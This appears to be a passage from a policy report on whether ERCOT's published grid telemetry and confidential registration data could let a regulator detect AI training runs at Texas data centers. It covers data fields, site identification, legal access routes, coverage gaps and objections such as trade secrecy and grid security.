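| Maximum and low power consumption | 300 MW and 60 MW | Limits declared by the QSE |
| Real power consumption | 190 MW | Probably a single reading |
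| Ramp rates up and down (new) | 20 MW a minute each way | Rates declared by the QSE |
| High and low dispatch limits | 290 MW and 90 MW | Calculated range for the next five minutes |
| Base point | 90 MW | ERCOT's instruction |
| Bid curve | 230 MW at up to $400 per MWh | Submitted by the QSE |
| Reserve capabilities, awards and self-provided reserves (new) | 0 MW | Telemetry and market results |

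None of these columns appears to be an average over time. Each row belongs to one dispatch run, and SCED uses the telemetered consumption at that moment to calculate how far the load can move. The state rule calls for data for each settlement interval, which is 15 minutes in ERCOT, so a site should have at least 96 rows a day, or about 288 if ERCOT includes every dispatch run.

That is easily fast enough to show a 200 MW increase lasting a week, but far too slow to show the rapid power cycles that researchers use to recognize training.

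The file also shows whether a site followed ERCOT's instructions. *Load Resource characteristics for “Loads in SCED 1.0”* (2013) states that ERCOT expects telemetered consumption to match the base point. If the file includes every run, an analyst can compare each reading with the base point from five minutes earlier. A mismatch might mean the operator was protecting a job, but it could also come from a control fault.

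On March 6, 2026, ERCOT's *M-B030626-01 60-Day SCED Disclosure Report* (2026) announced that the file's instructions, called base points, were blank for every online CLR from December 5, 2025. ERCOT posted the missing data on March 12, according to its follow-up notice, *M-B030626-02 60-Day SCED Disclosure Report* (2026). The replacement covers the 32 days from December 5 to January 5, and ERCOT says that files posted since March 7 are complete.

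Anyone who downloaded the original files and never replaced them would see consumption fall from 290 MW to 60 MW with no instruction listed. The bid and the public market price would suggest why, but an automated search for unexplained drops could flag the event by mistake. In February, ERCOT had also reissued some of the same files to add missing details about reserves.

ERCOT's *Public Data API Release Notes* describe a service that provides at least seven years of historical files and includes the 60-day report among its data products. An analyst could use the old files to learn how bitcoin mines and other controllable loads normally behave before looking for signs of AI training.

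ERCOT also publishes each change to a resource's operating plan 60 days later, so an analyst could tell a planned drop from a sudden one. The provisional controllable load resources (PCLRs) that ERCOT is preparing should eventually appear in the same reports, because ERCOT's approved definition makes them a type of CLR.

This much detail may not remain public. Under the same state rule that requires publication, "in no event will ERCOT disclose competitively sensitive consumption data." ERCOT publishes CLR consumption anyway, presumably because joining the market as a resource means accepting some of the same transparency as a power plant. An AI developer might argue that its consumption data is competitively sensitive because it reveals when the developer trains models. If the Public Utility Commission of Texas agreed, ERCOT could stop publishing the consumption column, which is the one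 of most interest to an AI regulator.

### Finding the data center behind a resource name

Power plants are easy to identify. According to Grid Status' *Source code for gridstatus.ercot*, the public list of generators seeking connection includes each project's name, company, county and point of connection.

Large loads get more protection. Rules from ERCOT (2025) call for a monthly report on connection requests of 75 MW or more, once ERCOT has the systems to produce it. The report will group requests by categories such as load zone, wires company, type of load, size and requested start date. ERCOT should have at least five customers in a load-type category before it publishes a total, and it can leave a category blank to avoid exposing a customer. The report could show how many megawatts of data centers are due to open in West Texas in a given quarter, but it won't name them.

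An analyst can still try to identify a site from its resource name. Grid Status wrote code to do this for batteries, which appeared in both the generation and load files until ERCOT gave them a separate file in December 2025. The code matches the first part of a battery's generation and load names, then links the battery to a public list that gives its county, capacity and year of opening. The code also contains seven manual entries for batteries whose pricing location it could not find automatically.

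The same method could help identify a data center that shares a substation with a power plant. Suppose a load first appears in the file in March with a maximum of 300 MW, and its name starts with the same letters as a wind farm's. The public generator list gives the wind farm's county. If only one 300 MW data center opened in that county that spring, the match is probably right. For a smaller site in a county with a dozen data centers, a match would be little more than a guess.

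Company names in the records may help a regulator, but they could also mislead it. ERCOT publishes a daily list showing which company makes decisions for each resource, but that company could be an energy trader that manages many sites. In a proposed change to its registration rules, ERCOT refers to registration by a load's owner "or its agent", so the registered company may not be the owner. Even the correct owner's name wouldn't identify a tenant that rents the chips.

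ERCOT itself has much better information. ERCOT's *RIOO User Guide Updating Existing Load Resource* (2023) describes a registration system that connects each load to its QSE, its telemetry points and its position in the network model. A transfer to another QSE or registered owner takes at least 45 days, so ERCOT should know about it before it happens. A regulator with access to this system could look up which site a code refers to, but would still have to ask who was using the computers.

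### Why utility contracts reveal less

A data center that joins ERCOT's market becomes subject to publication rules written with power plants in mind, and private contracts carry no equivalent rules. In Indiana, for example, Google's utility will report the number and hours of curtailments to the state confidentially, and the public may never see how the Fort Wayne site responded to a particular event.

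The same difference exists within Texas. ERCOT protects data about load reductions that a customer arranges with its own electricity retailer, including prices and instructions. This protection has no set end date, but it doesn't cover data related to a service that ERCOT buys. The public might therefore see a detailed record of a 100 MW cut that a data center made as part of an ERCOT service, but nothing about a cut of the same size that a neighboring data center arranged with its retailer.

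This gives a secretive AI company a reason to prefer a private contract, under which it can earn money for flexible power use without adding its consumption data to a public file.

### How a regulator could get the confidential data

ERCOT's rules allow several named government bodies to receive protected information, including the Texas utility commission, the state's Office of Public Utility Counsel, FERC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets. None of them regulates AI, so an AI regulator would have to rely on a general exception for disclosures required by "any law, regulation, or order."

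The company would normally find out about a demand for its data. Before handing over the data, ERCOT must notify the market participant that supplied it, argue for confidentiality and help that participant protect the information. ERCOT must also seek a protective order if the demand comes from an authority outside the small group named in the rules. A company that was notified could change how it ran its site from then on, but it couldn't alter telemetry that ERCOT had already stored. Requests for past data would therefore be harder to evade than future monitoring of the site.

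It would be simpler if the AI company agreed to share its grid records, which could be a condition of a license or a safety agreement. But ERCOT needs the consent of whoever supplied the data, which for telemetry is the QSE, so the AI company would have to put matching terms in its contract with the QSE, and perhaps with its landlord.

Even if an AI regulator had access to the data, its use of them could still be limited, because several of ERCOT's exceptions depend on the purpose. For example, ERCOT can share protected information with a research partner that signs a confidentiality agreement and does research for ERCOT. That would cover a study of how training affects grid stability, but probably not one that counted training runs for an AI regulator, unless ERCOT wanted the answer for its own work.

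The exception for cybersecurity incidents is similarly narrow. It lets ERCOT share information with a government cybersecurity agency to protect the grid or ERCOT's ability to do its job. If an AI model broke into an unrelated company, the incident would not obviously qualify, even if grid records could show whether the model's developer had really stopped training afterward.

A law that gave an AI regulator access to the data would therefore also need to govern how the data is used. It could, for example, let the regulator use a site's telemetry to check a declared pause but bar it from passing the telemetry to other companies or using it in an unrelated case.

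### Which sites would be missing

Of the three largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's ranking, only Stargate in Abilene is in Texas. It accounts for 824 MW of the three sites' combined 2,807 MW, or 29%. Even if every large Texas data center became a CLR, ERCOT's records would not cover the other two sites.

Participation within Texas is likely to be uneven, because the companies with the most urgent training runs have the strongest reasons to avoid interruption and the least need for the money. Suppose ten sites train leading models and ten do less urgent work. If two of the first group and eight of the second become CLRs, the program covers half of all the sites but only a fifth of those a regulator most wants to watch. A regulator who saw no suspicious increase at the ten participating sites for a year would have little reassurance about the other ten.

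The need for a fast grid connection has the opposite effect, because a developer may accept PCLR status rather than wait years for new power lines. The most urgent projects could then be among the best recorded, at least until the grid upgrades are finished and their owners can give up that status. It is not yet clear which effect will be stronger, because no PCLR is operating and no public count of CLRs separates AI data centers from bitcoin mines.

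Operators also choose how much of each site to make flexible, but the consumption reading covers the whole registered load regardless. If an operator declares 280 MW of a 300 MW site inflexible, its bid will reveal nothing about most of the computing, but the file will still show changes in the site's total grid consumption. On-site power is a more serious gap because the grid reading leaves it out.

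Mandatory telemetry for every large load would fill more of these gaps than any voluntary program. In June 2026, FERC raised this possibility for new sites of 50 MW or more in PJM. If PJM adopts it, new data centers of that size would have to send live consumption data even if they joined no demand-response program.

### The survey that a court stopped

The US government has already tried to collect energy data from a secretive computing industry. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, obtained emergency approval from the White House budget office for a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners, covering their facilities' electricity use and details of their mining equipment. EIA knew so little about the industry that its estimate of mining's share of US electricity use ranged from 0.6% to 2.3%.

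Federal agencies normally have to publish a plan for a survey like this and take public comments before starting. EIA used an emergency procedure to skip that step, arguing that the rising price of bitcoin could increase mining while winter weather strained the grid.

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued on February 22. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey the next day. He thought the plaintiffs were likely to show that EIA's reasons did not amount to an emergency. He also accepted that the survey could harm them through the cost of answering, the threat of prosecution if they refused, and the disclosure of proprietary information. In a settlement announced on March 1, EIA agreed to end the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had received and put any new version through the ordinary comment process.

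The case was mainly about procedure, and it did not establish that miners' electricity use was a trade secret or that the government could never ask for it. Riot was already selling demand response in ERCOT, so it was willing to share operating data when that was a condition of being paid. To avoid the same outcome, an AI regulator would need clear authority from a legislature and enough time for public comments. It could read ERCOT's 60-day file without either, because reading it imposes no new duty on anyone.

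EIA has since begun surveying data centers, starting with pilots. Surveys can reach sites that never join a flexibility program, so they are useful for finding out where large data centers are and how much electricity they use. They are less suited to tracking training, because a monthly or annual total doesn't show when a site used the power.

An AI regulator might not be able to see individual survey answers. When a federal agency collects data under a pledge to use it only for statistics, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act bars the agency from giving identifiable answers to a regulator for enforcement. The pledge encourages companies to answer honestly, so removing it could make the survey less accurate.

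### Energy monitoring in proposals to verify AI agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten methods for detecting whether a country is breaking an agreement through unauthorized training runs or data centers. It groups energy monitoring with satellite images, customs data and other methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country.

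Grid records are much more useful for finding data centers than for identifying training runs. A new load that draws 300 MW day and night is hard to hide from the utility that supplies it, even if the utility doesn't know what the power is used for. But a regulator cannot use the same records to distinguish an unauthorized training run from a permitted inference service of the same size. A government that wanted to conceal a data center could also build its own power plant or control the utility that keeps the records.

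Other proposals put the sensors closer to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and personnel-based methods such as whistleblower programs. Installing a device next to a chip requires access to the building, but the device can collect far more detailed evidence than a meter at the edge of the site, whether or not the operator has sold flexibility to the grid.

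Existing grid records could help a regulator decide where to use that access. If a company declared that a 200 MW cluster was idle and ERCOT's data showed it drawing full power, an inspector would have a good reason to visit. At a 5% false-alarm rate, though, most apparent training starts would have other causes, so a penalty based on the grid record alone would make little sense.

### The case for using grid records, and three objections

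Grid records already exist because ERCOT or a utility paid to collect them for other reasons, and creating an equally long history from scratch would take years. The records are time-stamped and can often be checked against a second meter. An operator that sent false figures to hide a training run would also interfere with its own dispatch and settlement, and might break market rules.

The most obvious objection is trade secrecy, because a rival that knew when a competitor's cluster filled up or emptied might guess when its next model was due. The existing 60-day delay provides some protection, but a model can take longer than that to go from training to release, so rivals could still learn of a release in advance from the file. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping its own copy confidential, but this would not help with the version that ERCOT already publishes. A company could reasonably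 object if a regulator attached names to the codes and released the results.

Grid security concerns apply more to live data and precise locations than to old consumption figures. Someone who knew where several 500 MW loads were and when they were all running could plan an attack to disconnect them together. ERCOT separately protects GPS coordinates, detailed grid maps and details of how its computers connect to other companies' systems. A regulator checking a two-week pause wouldn't need any of this information in real time. It could receive delayed data under a site number and keep the key that links numbers to addresses in a separate system.

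The third objection is that monitoring could drive companies out of programs that help prevent blackouts. If our example site left ERCOT's market to escape scrutiny, ERCOT would lose the ability to cut the site's load by 230 MW during a shortage. An ordinary CLR could leave fairly easily, because stopping a load resource, like most registration updates, requires about 30 days' notice. The owner of a PCLR has to give 120 days' notice and could lose access to most of its power, so it would be much more likely to stay.

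We don't know how many companies would leave the program. Operators of CLRs already accept publication of their data after 60 days, which suggests that some companies will tolerate considerable disclosure, but many CLRs may be bitcoin mines, which have no training schedule to keep secret. A regulator could remove most of the incentive to leave by requiring the same consumption data from every large data center, whether or not it offered flexibility. An operator that left would then lose its payments and still have to report its power use.
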